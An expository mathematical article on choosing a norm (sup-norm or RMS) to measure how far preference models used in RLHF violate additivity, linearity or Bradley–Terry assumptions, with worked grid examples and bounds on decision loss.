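# Which norm to use for measuring how far a preference model's structural assumptions are violated

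## Structural assumptions and the distance to the nearest model that satisfies them

A preference model describes mathematically what a person or group would choose. Psychologists and economists have worked with such models since at least the 1920s, and AI developers now depend on them too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the language model to give higher-scoring answers.

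Preference models rely on simplifying assumptions about the structure of preferences. For example, a model of flat-hunting might add a value for size to a value for location, which assumes that neither affects the worth of the other. Real preferences violate such assumptions to varying degrees. One way to measure the violation is to find the model that satisfies the assumption and is closest to the true preferences, then measure the remaining distance. Distance can reasonably mean the largest error on any option, the squared error averaged over options, or the share of pairs of options that the model puts in the wrong order. A violation that is tiny on one of these measures can be large on another. Which one to use depends on what people do with the model, and often they build a system that optimises it.

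### Value functions and comparison data

A *value function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. V is the true value function. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), give the conditions under which such a function exists. Preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options the person ranks one at least as high as the other. They must also be transitive, meaning that if the person ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, they rank a at least as high as c. These two conditions are also sufficient if the set of options is finite or countably infinite.

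A value function in this bare sense represents only the order of the options. Taking the logarithm of every number in a list of positive values preserves that order, so the result represents the same preferences. The sizes of the numbers are meaningful only with richer information, such as choices between gambles, judgements of how much better one option is than another, or noisy comparisons.

*Comparison data* are records of which of two options somebody preferred. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write each record as a triplet: a context (say, a question to a chatbot), the option that won and the option that lost. The compared options are drawn from the *sampling distribution*. People are not perfectly consistent, and they differ from one another, so the same pair can have different winners on different occasions,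 and each pair therefore has a probability that one option beats the other.

A *link function* connects these probabilities to values. It turns the difference V(x) − V(y) into the probability that a person prefers x to y; it never falls as the difference grows, and it equals one half at zero. The most common choice is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With it, an advantage of 0.5 in value wins about 62% of comparisons, and an advantage of 3 about 95%. To anyone who knows the link, choice frequencies therefore carry information about the size of a value difference as well as its sign, and V gets a unit. (How much of V a finite set of comparisons pins down is a harder matter.)

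### Three structural assumptions

A *structural assumption* is a restriction on the form that preferences may take. Additivity over attributes is the oldest and plainest example. It applies when each option is a bundle of attributes, as a flat has a size, a location and a rent, and it is the claim that an option's value is a sum with one term per attribute:

f(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Each uᵢ can have any shape. Additivity only rules out interaction, where the worth of a change in one attribute depends on the level of another. Bouyssou and Pirlot argue that the sum is not an arbitrary choice, because the analyst assesses the uᵢ precisely so that the sum works, and because a simple model suits the limits of human cognition. They also point out that taking exponentials turns a sum into a product and preserves order. If V is size times quality (both positive), then V is not additive,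 but its logarithm is, and the two functions rank all options identically. Whether additivity fails can thus depend on whether the numbers in V matter or only their order.

Linearity in features is the claim that value is a weighted sum of measured features, with fixed weights:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

When the features are plain quantities, linearity is stricter than additivity. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who would rather own three pairs of trousers and no jacket than three jackets and no trousers, but who would also rather have three of each than six pairs of trousers. No fixed weight per garment fits both preferences, because the first requires trousers to have the larger weight and the second requires jackets to. An additive function can represent both, because it can give the fourth pair of trousers less value than the first. Linearity can be looser than additivity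 when a feature may depend on several attributes at once, so the linearity assumption is only meaningful once the features are specified.

Additivity and linearity restrict the form of a value function that is already assumed to exist, whereas the *Bradley–Terry model* includes the assumption that a value function underlies the comparisons. Each option has one score, and for every pair the log-odds of preferring one option to the other equal the difference of their scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes it as the foundational preference model for RLHF.

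Pukdee and colleagues prove that comparison probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form exactly when each option can be assigned a positive number so that the odds on every pair are the ratio of the two options' numbers. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and B to C 75% of the time, they must prefer A to C 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1).

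Suppose that they prefer A to C only 75% of the time. Then the Bradley–Terry model is false, but A, B and C still have a clear order, and another link function might fit the figures. A cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, is a more serious violation because no scalar reward can perfectly capture such preferences (*Mind the Gap*, 2026). Raheja and Pochhi trace cycles to different attributes dominating in different pairs, and they identify differences in annotators' tastes as a second source of violations.

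Preferences can also fall between these cases, with a consistent order but no set of scores that fits them under any link. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. Their fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort falls in the same order. A buyer always chooses the more economical car when the gap is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. The buyer prefers car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 to car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 to car 4 always.

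If each car had a single score, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to be wider than the gap between cars 3 and 4, because 6/8 exceeds 5/8. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 would have to be wider than the gap between cars 2 and 4. Car 1 should then beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but it does not. This argument assumes only that the link never decreases, so switching to another nondecreasing link would not help. An ordinal value function exists here, with car 1 best and car 4 worst, but there is no value function whose differences explain the comparisons.

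This failure resembles a failure of additivity. If a table of comparison probabilities comes from scores, inverting the link function makes each entry the sum of a row term and a column term. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013, an online reissue of a 1960 paper) uses the same mathematical result to handle both probabilistic choice and independent attributes.

The two sorts of assumption usually appear together in practice, so they are easy to confuse. *Mind the Gap* distinguishes them. Its measure of misfit is the lowest average training loss within the model class, minus the average of the lowest losses attainable on each pair separately. This measure is zero when two conditions hold, either of which can fail without the other: the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward function, and that reward function belongs to the class.

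### A 10-by-10 example

In one example, two attributes have 10 levels each, which makes 100 options. The option (a, b) has level a on the first attribute and level b on the second. An option is worth 0.5 if exactly one of its attributes is at the top level, 10, and 0 otherwise. So 18 options are worth 0.5, and the other 82, including the double-top option (10, 10), are worth 0. Two drugs would follow this pattern if each worked only at full dose and they cancelled each other out when a patient took both at full dose.

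No additive function fits. Suppose V(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), and look at the four options that combine levels 1 and 10. The two single-top options, (10, 1) and (1, 10), have a total value of

u(10) + v(1) + u(1) + v(10) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The double-top option and the ordinary option (1, 1) have the total u(10) + v(10) + u(1) + v(1), the same four terms in another order. Additivity would therefore give this pair a total of 1 as well, but their true total is 0.

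Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot make these preferences additive, although it worked for size times quality. An additive function would need u(10) > u(1) because (10, 1) beats (1, 1), but it would also need u(1) > u(10) because (1, 10) beats (10, 10). Both cannot hold, so no additive function can even put the options in the right order.

Whether V is linear in features depends on which features are included. With one indicator per level of each attribute, the linear functions are exactly the additive ones, so they cannot represent V either. Adding a feature that equals 1 when both attributes are at the top level and 0 otherwise makes V linear, with weights of 0.5 for each top level and −1 for the combination. The example does not violate the Bradley–Terry model. If people compare these options with probabilities that follow the logistic link, V itself supplies the scores. They will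 then prefer a single-top option to an ordinary one about 62% of the time and split evenly between the double-top option and an ordinary one.

### The model class, the structural distance and the decision loss

The *model class* is the set of all functions that satisfy the structural assumption. The additive functions in the example make up a class with 19 free parameters: 20 level values, less one because a constant can move from u to v without changing any sum. An unrestricted function on the 100 options has 100. The *structural distance* is the smallest distance from the true preferences to any member of the class F:

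d(V, F) = inf { ‖V − f‖ : f in F }

The double bars stand for the chosen norm, which turns the 100 separate errors into one number. "Inf" is the infimum, the greatest number that no member of the class gets below. The definition uses the infimum rather than the minimum because sometimes there is no nearest member. For example, if everybody always prefers A to B, spreading the Bradley–Terry scores further apart can bring the predicted probability as close to 1 as we like, but no finite scores reach 1. The structural distance is then zero, even though the preferences are outside the class. For additive or linear functions on a finite list of options, a nearest member always exists, though several may be equally near.

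When the assumption in question is Bradley–Terry itself, there may be no V to measure from, so the definition has to start from the comparison probabilities. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, do this for any fixed link function. They square the entry-by-entry gaps between the table of true probabilities and the table that a given set of scores would produce, then take the root of the sum. They call the infimum of this quantity over all permitted sets of scores the separation distance. They also keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1 and bound the scores, which rules out the runaway case just described. Shah and colleagues let the link vary too. They prove that for any number of options from four upwards, there are preferences, consistent in their order, whose average squared gap from every such table stays above a fixed positive constant.

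However, a small distance between preference probabilities can correspond to a large distance between values. Under the logistic link, a preference probability of 0.999 corresponds to a value difference of about 6.9, and a probability of 0.9999 to about 9.2, so a change of less than 0.001 in the probability changes the value difference by more than 2. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied a related problem, inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour using an assumed model of how rewards lead to behaviour. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

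What makes any of this matter is that somebody acts on the model. The *decision loss* is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option that a system chooses by optimising the model:

loss(f) = max V(x) − V(x_f), where x_f is the option that f scores highest.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) calls the same quantity instantaneous regret, the name used in research on bandits (problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes a noisy reward). If several options tie for the highest score, the loss depends on which of them the system picks, and a guarantee has to cover the worst case. In the 10-by-10 example, the loss is either 0, if the system picks one of the 18 good options, or 0.5, the maximum, if it picks the double-top option.

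### The nearest model is not the fitted model

A class can contain a function close to V even if the learned model is not close to V. V describes the true preferences, if a value function exists. The member of the class nearest to V is g, and the *fitted model*, f̂, is the member that a learning procedure returns. The structural distance is the distance from V to g, but a user of the system is affected by the distance from V to f̂.

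Since no member of the class is closer to V than g, the structural distance is a floor under the error of every fitted model, in the same norm. It is never a ceiling. The triangle inequality supplies a ceiling only with an extra term:

‖V − g‖ ≤ ‖V − f̂‖ ≤ ‖V − g‖ + ‖g − f̂‖

More data cannot lower the minimum error. Shah and colleagues generated comparisons from the difficult kind of preferences described above and fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each option one score and uses a normal distribution in place of the logistic link. The average squared error of the fit stayed above a constant as the number of options and comparisons grew. On the same data, a more flexible method that does not require one score per option brought the error towards zero.

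Even with unlimited data, f̂ need not converge to g, because the learning procedure has its own measure of closeness. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores by a least-squares projection, which takes the log-odds for all pairs and finds the closest set that Bradley–Terry scores could have produced. This projection is well defined whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. The usual likelihood training also ends at a projection, but it measures closeness differently, so the two results can differ when the model is false. Makur and Singh therefore use separate symbols for the scores that best fit the true probabilities by likelihood and the scores estimated from data. For the theory, they approximate the separation distance by the gap at the likelihood's best fit, which is easier to analyse. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*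 (2024) makes a similar substitution and proves that, under some regularity conditions, the more convenient measure stays within constant factors of the distance to the class. Such a result applies to the norm in which it was proved and does not automatically carry over to other norms.

The nearest model is not necessarily the best one to optimise. In the 10-by-10 example, some additive functions have no decision loss. One such function gives 0.5 to the top level of one attribute, −0.1 to the top level of the other, and 0 to everything else. Its highest score goes to options with the first attribute at the top level and the second below it, all of which are truly worth 0.5. A system that optimises this function therefore makes a perfect choice, even though the function is badly wrong about half of the good options. So knowing that no additive function fits V is not enough to determine how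 much decision loss an additive model will cause, because that depends on which additive model the system ends up with.

### What a distance should ignore, and what it has to do

Adding a constant to every value changes neither the comparisons nor the best option, so a sensible distance between value functions ignores it. The distance to the nearest additive function does this automatically, because a constant added to V can also be added to f, which remains additive. A linear class needs an intercept for this, which Liu and colleagues obtain by appending a feature that always equals 1.

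Rescaling is less clear-cut, because multiplying V by a positive number preserves the ranking but can change ‖V − f‖ if f stays fixed. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use this to argue against measuring the plain Euclidean distance between reward functions. A reward function and a large positive multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart even though they agree on every ranking. Worse, a reward function scaled down almost to zero is very close to its own negative, which reverses every ranking. They instead remove irrelevant differences and rescale each reward function to a standard size before measuring.

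That remedy is right when the scale of V is arbitrary. When V has a unit, as it does under a known link function, the objection is much weaker, because if the range of V is tiny, so is the most that anyone can lose by choosing badly. The structural distance to an additive class and the decision loss both double when V doubles, so one can compare them directly if they are in the same unit. To compare different problems, it makes sense to divide by the range of V, which is 0.5 in the 10-by-10 example. A distance that uses only the order of options doesn't require matching units or dividing by the range, but it also doesn't show how serious a mistake is.

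A structural distance has to pass two tests, the first of which is whether it bounds the decision loss. Skalse and Abate want a distance between the learned and the true reward that is small if, and only if, it would be safe to optimise the learned one. Safety requires the "only if", because without it the distance could be small even when optimising is unsafe. A distance that satisfies the "only if" but not the "if" is sometimes large when optimising would be safe, but such a false alarm is less serious. Skalse and colleagues ask for both directions, as an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

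The other test is whether an analyst can estimate the distance from a finite set of comparisons. The analyst can't observe V and has only noisy wins and losses on pairs drawn from some sampling distribution, with perhaps no record of the option that the optimised system will choose. The two tests conflict here because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, checking a learned reward function on a test set guarantees accuracy only on the distribution behind that test set, and optimisation moves the system away from that distribution.

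## The largest error: sup-norm distance and the bound it gives on decision loss

The bluntest way to compare a model with the true preferences is to find the option on which the model is most wrong. The *sup-norm distance* between V and a function f is the size of that one error:

‖V − f‖∞ = max |V(x) − f(x)|, over all options x.

"Sup" is short for supremum, which replaces the maximum when there are infinitely many options and no single error is the largest. In this norm, the structural distance is the lowest worst-case error that any model in the class can achieve. The norm is demanding, because a model that is nearly perfect on 99 options and badly wrong on the hundredth is far from V. But a small sup-norm distance limits the decision loss whichever options are available.

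### Closed paths

For additivity over two attributes, the RAND Corporation asked how to tell whether a sum of two one-variable functions can approximate a given function of two variables to within a given tolerance. Diliberto and Straus (1951), in *On the approximation of a function of several variables by the sum*, thought this problem was probably unsolvable when the distance exactly equals the tolerance, because a finite computation generally gives only an approximation. They solved the slightly easier problem of calculating the distance to any desired accuracy.

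Their solution uses closed paths. Lay the options out on a grid, with one attribute along each side. A closed path moves from option to option, changing one attribute at each step and alternating between the two attributes, until it returns to its starting point. It always has an even number of points. Give the points plus and minus signs in turn and take the average of V with those signs:

r(V) = [V(x₁) − V(x₂) + V(x₃) − … − V(x₂ₙ)] / 2n

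This average is zero for any additive function. The points pair off into neighbours that share a level of the first attribute and have opposite signs, so the terms for that attribute cancel. The terms for the other attribute cancel in the same way. So for any additive f, r(V) equals r(V − f), which is an average of errors with signs attached and cannot be larger in size than the largest error. Every closed path therefore gives a lower bound on the structural distance.

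The hard part is to show that the best of these lower bounds is the distance itself. Diliberto and Straus proved that it is:

d(V, additive functions) = sup |r(V)|, over all closed paths.

This is a *duality* result, because it turns a minimisation over functions into a maximisation over paths. It was proved first for continuous functions on a square and then for any bounded function, which covers finite grids.

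In the 10-by-10 example, the values along the path (1, 1), (1, 10), (10, 10), (10, 1) are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The alternating average is (0 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5)/4 = −0.25, so the distance is at least 0.25. The constant function 0.25 is additive and differs from every option's value by 0.25, so the distance is exactly 0.25.

The distance is 0.25 on any grid from 2 by 2 up, because the path uses only the bottom and top levels of each attribute, and the constant function is wrong by 0.25 on every option however many levels lie between them. This is the largest distance possible for values between 0 and 0.5, since a constant halfway between the lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range.

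The shortest useful closed paths are rectangles. Diliberto and Straus note that V is exactly additive if the alternating average is zero on every rectangle. But checking rectangles alone does not always show how far V is from additive, as this table of values shows.

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a = 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

No rectangle here has an alternating average above 0.75. But the six non-zero entries form a closed path along which the values alternate between 1 and −1. The alternating average on this path is 1, so the distance is at least 1. The zero function has a largest error of 1, so the distance is exactly 1. Checking only rectangles would underestimate it by a quarter.

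A single rectangle gives the exact distance when the mixed second derivative of V is continuous and never negative, a result that *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) credits to Rivlin and Sibner. This condition means that having more of one attribute never reduces the value of adding more of the other. For example, if V = xy, where x is size and y is quality, and both run from 1 to 3, the four corners of the grid give (1 − 3 + 9 − 3)/4 = 1. The additive function 2x + 2y − 4 has the error (x − 2)(y − 2), which never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the distance is 1. The logarithm of V is additive and ranks the options in the same order as V, so the sup-norm distance measures a failure of additivity in V's values rather than in the order of the options.

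### Computing the distance on a grid

*Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* also remarks that the path formula is not easy to calculate. On a 10-by-10 grid, there are about 1.6 trillion closed paths that use no level of either attribute for more than one pair of neighbours, so checking them one at a time is hopeless. A linear programme, meaning the minimisation of a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, avoids the problem:

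minimise e, subject to −e ≤ V(a, b) − u(a) − v(b) ≤ e for every option (a, b).

The unknowns are e and the 20 level values, and each of the 100 options contributes two inequalities. Standard software solves a problem of this size almost instantly and returns both the distance and an additive function that achieves it.

Linear features work the same way, except that the unknowns are the feature weights and an intercept instead of the level values. *Chebyshev approximation for multivariate functions* (2015) shows that the largest error is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum a search finds is also a global minimum.

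The linear programme is connected to the closed paths through its dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value. The dual assigns positive and negative weights to the options so that the weights in every row and every column sum to zero. The simplest such assignments are closed paths with alternating signs.

Other methods work with the paths directly. They treat each level of each attribute as a node in a network. Each option supplies a link with weight V from its first level to its second, and a return link with weight −V. The average weight around a loop in this network is the alternating average on a closed path, so the distance is the largest loop average. Karp's fast algorithm for such problems does not list the loops. Golitschek and Schneider describe a related algorithm, which one of them had already used to approximate functions of two variables by functions of one variable.

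The oldest method, which Diliberto and Straus called levelling, can be done by hand. It subtracts from each row the midpoint between that row's largest and smallest entries, does the same for each column, and repeats. The largest remaining entry in absolute value never increases, and it converges to the distance. *On the Diliberto-Straus algorithm for the uniform approximation by a sum of two algebras* (Asgarova and Ismailov, 2016) extends the proof of convergence to many domains that are not rectangles. (In the simplest case, an "algebra" is the set of continuous functions of one attribute.) In the 10-by-10 example, every row has the midpoint 0.25, so one pass over the rows leaves 0.25 or −0.25 everywhere, and further passes change nothing.

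An analyst can also check whether a candidate function is the nearest one. Asgarova, Huseynli and Ismailov (2022), in *A Chebyshev type alternation theorem for best approximation by a sum of two algebras*, proved that a sum is nearest to V if and only if its error alternates between plus and minus its maximum absolute value along some closed or infinite path. On a finite grid, an infinite path has to repeat itself, so there is always a closed one. Even with a poor candidate, the analyst can bound the distance without solving for it if the candidate's error changes sign at every step of a closed path. The distance is then at least the smallest absolute error on that path, as Asgarova and Ismailov (2024) proved in *A note on the approximation by a sum of two algebras*, and at most the candidate's largest absolute error anywhere.

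Much of this theory is specific to two attributes. Diliberto and Straus claimed that their results carried over to more, but a 1980 paper is titled *A straightforward generalization of Diliberto and Straus' algorithm does not work*, and Asgarova and colleagues know of no reasonable counterpart to their paths for sums of three or more parts. Kelley's *A note on the approximation of functions of several variables by sums* (1978) showed that a continuous function of several variables still has a nearest additive function. The linear programme doesn't depend on the path theory and works for any number of attributes, but its size is a problem. Six attributes with ten levels each need only 61 unknowns, but they produce a million options and therefore two million inequalities.

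### Why the loss is at most twice the largest error

Suppose a system optimises a model f whose largest error is e, and it chooses from a *menu*, the set of options available at the time. Let x* be the option on the menu with the highest true value, and x_f the one with the highest score under f. The proof takes three steps.

1. The model underrates the best option by at most e, so V(x*) ≤ f(x*) + e.
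2. The system chose x_f because nothing on the menu scores higher, so f(x*) ≤ f(x_f).
3. The model overrates the chosen option by at most e, so f(x_f) ≤ V(x_f) + e.

Putting the three together gives V(x*) ≤ V(x_f) + 2e. The decision loss, V(x*) − V(x_f), is therefore at most 2e.

The bound holds for any number of options, however they were selected, and for any class of model, however it was trained. This generality is the main attraction of the sup-norm. But e must be the error of the model that the system actually optimises, which can be larger than the structural distance.

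The bound has a factor of 2 because the model can underrate the best option by up to e and overrate a worse one by up to e, so the difference between their scores can be wrong by up to 2e. If the optimiser is imperfect, its shortfall is added to the bound. For example, if it finds an option whose score is within 0.1 of the highest, the loss is at most 2e + 0.1.

### The example attains the bound

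In the 10-by-10 example, the nearest additive function has a largest error of 0.25, so the bound on its loss is 0.5, which is the whole range of V. The loss can be that large because the nearest function gives all 100 options the same score, so a system that optimises it could choose any of them. If it chooses one of the 82 worthless options, it loses 0.5. If it chooses uniformly at random, it loses 0.41 on average.

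The nearest function is unique, so choosing a different one would not help. Every ordinary option (a, b) lies on a closed path with (a, 10), (10, 10) and (10, b), and the alternating average on that path is 0.25 in size. If a function's errors never exceed 0.25, they can produce this average only if they are exactly 0.25 in size, with alternating signs, at all four points. The function's score must then be 0.25 at each of these points. Together, these paths cover the whole grid, so its score is 0.25 everywhere.

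A very small change to the function breaks the tie and can produce the same loss. If we add 0.005 to the score for the top level of each attribute, the largest error rises from 0.25 to 0.26, and the double-top option, which is worth nothing, has the highest score. The system then loses 0.5, against a bound of 0.52. If we add 0.005 for the top level of the first attribute but subtract 0.005 for the top level of the second, the highest scores go to options that are worth 0.5, and the loss is zero. The two functions are almost equally close to V, but optimising the first gives the worst possible result and optimising the second gives the best.

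The sup-norm error therefore limits how bad the choice can be, but it does not predict how bad it will be. The additive function from the previous section that gave 0.5 to one top level and −0.1 to the other also shows this. Its largest error is 0.6, more than double the minimum, yet it loses nothing on the full menu.

That function does worse on smaller menus. When the only options are (1, 10), which is worth 0.5, and (10, 10), which is worth nothing, it chooses (10, 10). No additive function can rank both (1, 10) above (10, 10) and (10, 1) above (1, 1), so every additive function can lose 0.5 on at least one of those pairs. In this example, then, no additive model can guarantee a loss below 0.5 on every menu, and the nearest model's guarantee is the best available.

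The loss does not average out over many decisions. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound by Bogunovic and Krause for systems that learn as they make repeated choices. Over T rounds, the total loss in the worst case is at least proportional to e times T. The known guarantees for such systems allow even more loss, because they multiply e by a factor that grows with the number of features.

### Randomised policies

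Many systems choose at random from a distribution over options, which researchers call a *policy*. A language model is one, since it can give different answers to the same question. The value of a policy π is the average value of the options that it selects:

V(π) = Σ π(x) V(x)

We can define f(π) in the same way. The difference between V(π) and f(π) is an average of individual errors, so it is also at most e. The three steps therefore also hold for policies. If a developer picks the policy with the highest f(π) from some set, that policy is at most 2e worse than the best one in the set.

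The bound also holds when developers penalise the policy for moving far from the language model they started with, as they usually do in RLHF. The penalty depends on the policy and not on the value function, so it is the same whether the policy is judged by f or by V. The policy that maximises f(π) minus the penalty is therefore at most 2e short of the maximum of V(π) minus the penalty. Because the bound applies to value net of the penalty, it doesn't limit how much true value is lost by imposing the penalty.

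### A constant error is harmless

Adding a constant to every score can change the largest error without changing any choice. If a model overrates every option by 10, its largest error is 10 and the bound on decision loss is 20, even though choosing by its scores loses nothing.

To get a sharper bound, write h = V − f for the error with its sign. Then

V(x*) − V(x_f) = [f(x*) − f(x_f)] + [h(x*) − h(x_f)]

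The first bracket is never positive because x_f has the highest score, so the loss is at most the range of h (its largest value minus its smallest). Half this range is the largest error that remains after adding the best possible constant to f, and it replaces e in the bound. It is zero for the model that overrates everything by 10.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons determines its scores only up to an additive constant, so the plain sup-norm error depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. Half the range of the errors is the figure to report because it doesn't depend on that choice.

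Measuring errors on pairs from the start also avoids the constant, and it works even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is in doubt and there may be no V. *Application of log-Chebyshev approximation and tropical algebra to multicriteria problems of pairwise comparisons* (2026) starts with a table of positive ratios, one for each pair of options, and fits one positive number per option so that the ratios of these numbers approximate the table. It minimises the largest gap between the logarithms of the fitted and given ratios, and it obtains the solution directly by tropical algebra, in which taking the maximum replaces addition. If the given ratios are odds of preference, the logarithms of the fitted numbers are Bradley–Terry scores and the gap is an error in log-odds.

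In the earlier case, people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time, so all three log-odds are log 3, or about 1.10. Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the score differences sum to zero, but the true log-odds sum to 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.10 = 1.10. The three errors round the loop must therefore add up to 1.10, so at least one of them is about 0.37 or more. Spacing the scores 0.73 apart keeps the largest error to this minimum. These scores predict preferences of 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 81% for A over C, compared with the true 75% for each.

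Measuring errors on pairs removes the factor of 2. If the model's log-odds are wrong by at most e for every pair, then the true log-odds of people preferring a rival to the top-scoring option are at most e, because the model predicts log-odds of zero or less for every rival. In the A, B and C case, the bound guarantees that people prefer each rival to the chosen option, A, at most 59% of the time. In fact, they prefer A to both rivals.

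### One irrelevant option can set the distance

The most common complaint about the sup-norm is that the worst-modelled option determines its value, even if that option does not affect the decision. Suppose there are 100 flats, one for each combination of a size level a and a location level b, each from 1 to 10. A flat is worth a + b, except that the flat with the lowest level on both attributes is uninhabitable and worth −38 instead of 2.

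Any rectangle with this flat at one corner has an alternating average of 10 in size, so every additive function has a largest error of at least 10. The nearest additive function reaches this minimum by adding 10 to a + b and then subtracting 20 for each attribute at its bottom level, which makes it wrong by exactly 10 about every flat. The bound therefore allows a loss of 20. The other 99 flats are worth between 3 and 20, so choosing any of them loses at most 17, and the guarantee rules out only the uninhabitable flat. The actual loss is zero, because the nearest function gives its highest score to the flat at the top on both attributes, which is the best one.

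Minimising the largest error can even make decisions worse. In the example, the nearest function reduces the error on the uninhabitable flat by underrating every other flat with the lowest level of one attribute. It ranks a flat at (2, 2), worth 4, above one at (1, 10), worth 11, so choosing by it loses 7. The function a + b is wrong by 40 about the uninhabitable flat, but it ranks the best flat first in every menu of flats.

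A guarantee for every menu has to count every option, because an option that is irrelevant on one menu can decide the outcome on another. Suppose the buyer can also stay put, which is worth 0, and the model scores this option correctly. Now the only flat on the market is the uninhabitable one, which seemed irrelevant before. The function a + b gives it a score of 2, so the buyer moves in and loses 38. The range of the error is 40, so the sharper bound is nearly exact here.

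Which side is right depends on what the analyst knows about future menus. If the menu is fixed and a bad option has no chance of being chosen, a large error on that option causes no decision loss, and the sup-norm overstates the danger. If future menus are unknown, ignoring the error is risky, and optimisation adds to the risk because a system that searches for high scores tends to select options that its model overrates. Liu and colleagues use a compromise, *gap-adjusted misspecification*, which allows larger errors on options whose value is further below the best.

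## The average error: how expected squared distance is defined and computed

One badly modelled option can set the sup-norm distance on its own. Averaging the errors prevents this, but an average needs weights, so the analyst has to say how often each option counts. Let μ(x) be the probability of drawing option x from the sampling distribution. The *expected squared error* of a function f is

E[(V − f)²] = Σ μ(x) (V(x) − f(x))²

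The square root of the expected squared distance, the *RMS error* (root mean square), is in the same unit as V. In this norm, the structural distance is the lowest RMS error that any model in the class can reach. Squaring makes one error of 2 count as much as four errors of 1, so large errors still matter, but a large error on a rare option adds little.

### Why the nearest model is an orthogonal projection

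Adding two additive functions, or multiplying one by a constant, gives another additive function. The same is true of functions that are linear in a fixed set of features. With squared error, such a class behaves like a flat plane in a space with one dimension per option. V is a point off the plane, and the nearest point on the plane is the foot of the perpendicular from V.

Two functions are perpendicular, or *orthogonal*, if their product averages to zero under the sampling distribution. So g is the member of the class nearest to V exactly when

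E[(V − g) h] = 0 for every h in the class.

To see why, take any other member f and split its error into two parts, V − f = (V − g) + (g − f). Squaring and averaging gives

E[(V − f)²] = E[(V − g)²] + E[(g − f)²]

The cross term is zero because g − f is in the class. So f's error can't be smaller than g's, and the errors are equal only if f agrees with g on every option with positive probability. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) uses the general version of this result, in which every closed subspace of a Hilbert space (a space with this kind of averaged product, possibly of infinite dimension) has a unique orthogonal projection.

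The equation also improves on the triangle inequality, which gave only lower and upper bounds on the error of a fitted model. Here the expected squared error of f̂ is exactly the squared structural distance plus the squared distance between f̂ and g.

For a class that is linear in d features plus an intercept, the condition means that the error averages zero and is uncorrelated with each feature. This gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, and solving them is ordinary least squares weighted by μ.

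### Additive functions: subtracting row and column means

Every additive function of two attributes is a weighted sum of indicators, each equal to 1 on a single row or column of the grid and 0 elsewhere. Applying the condition to each indicator shows that the error of the nearest additive function averages zero in every row and column. Müller (2025), in *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions*, proves the corresponding result for a larger class, sums of functions that each depend on two attributes. The best approximation in that class is the one whose totals match the original's for every pair of levels.

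If all options are equally likely, the nearest additive function is

g(a, b) = (mean of row a) + (mean of column b) − (mean of the whole grid)

The average of g along row a equals the mean of row a of V, as the condition requires, and the same holds for columns. We can compute the error V − g directly by subtracting each row's mean from its entries, then subtracting each resulting column's mean from its entries. This is the levelling method of Diliberto and Straus with means instead of midpoints, and one pass is always enough.

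Statisticians call this calculation a two-way *analysis of variance*, or ANOVA. The *main effect* of a level is the mean of its row or column minus the mean of the whole grid, and the *interaction* is the remainder after the main effects, V − g.

In the 10-by-10 example, the mean of the grid is 0.09. The row with the first attribute at its top level has a mean of 0.45, and every other row has a mean of 0.05. The columns have the same means. The nearest additive function therefore scores the options as follows.

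| Options | Number | True value | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Single-top | 18 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Double-top | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 |

The squared errors sum to 0.81. Dividing by 100 gives an expected squared error of 0.0081, and taking the square root gives an RMS error of 0.09. The sup-norm distance was 0.25, and the function nearest in that norm was flat.

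On an m-by-m grid, the RMS distance is (1 − 1/m)/m. Let A equal 1 if the first attribute is at the top level and 0 otherwise, and let B do the same for the second attribute. Then V = 0.5A + 0.5B − AB, and subtracting the row and column means leaves the interaction −(A − 1/m)(B − 1/m). Each bracket has RMS value √((1/m)(1 − 1/m)), and because A and B are independent, their product has RMS value (1 − 1/m)/m. This is 0.25 on a 2-by-2 grid, 0.09 on a 10-by-10 grid and about 0.01 on a 100-by-100 grid. As the grid grows, the RMS distance tends to zero, although the sup-norm distance stays at 0.25 and the error on the double-top option approaches 1 in size.

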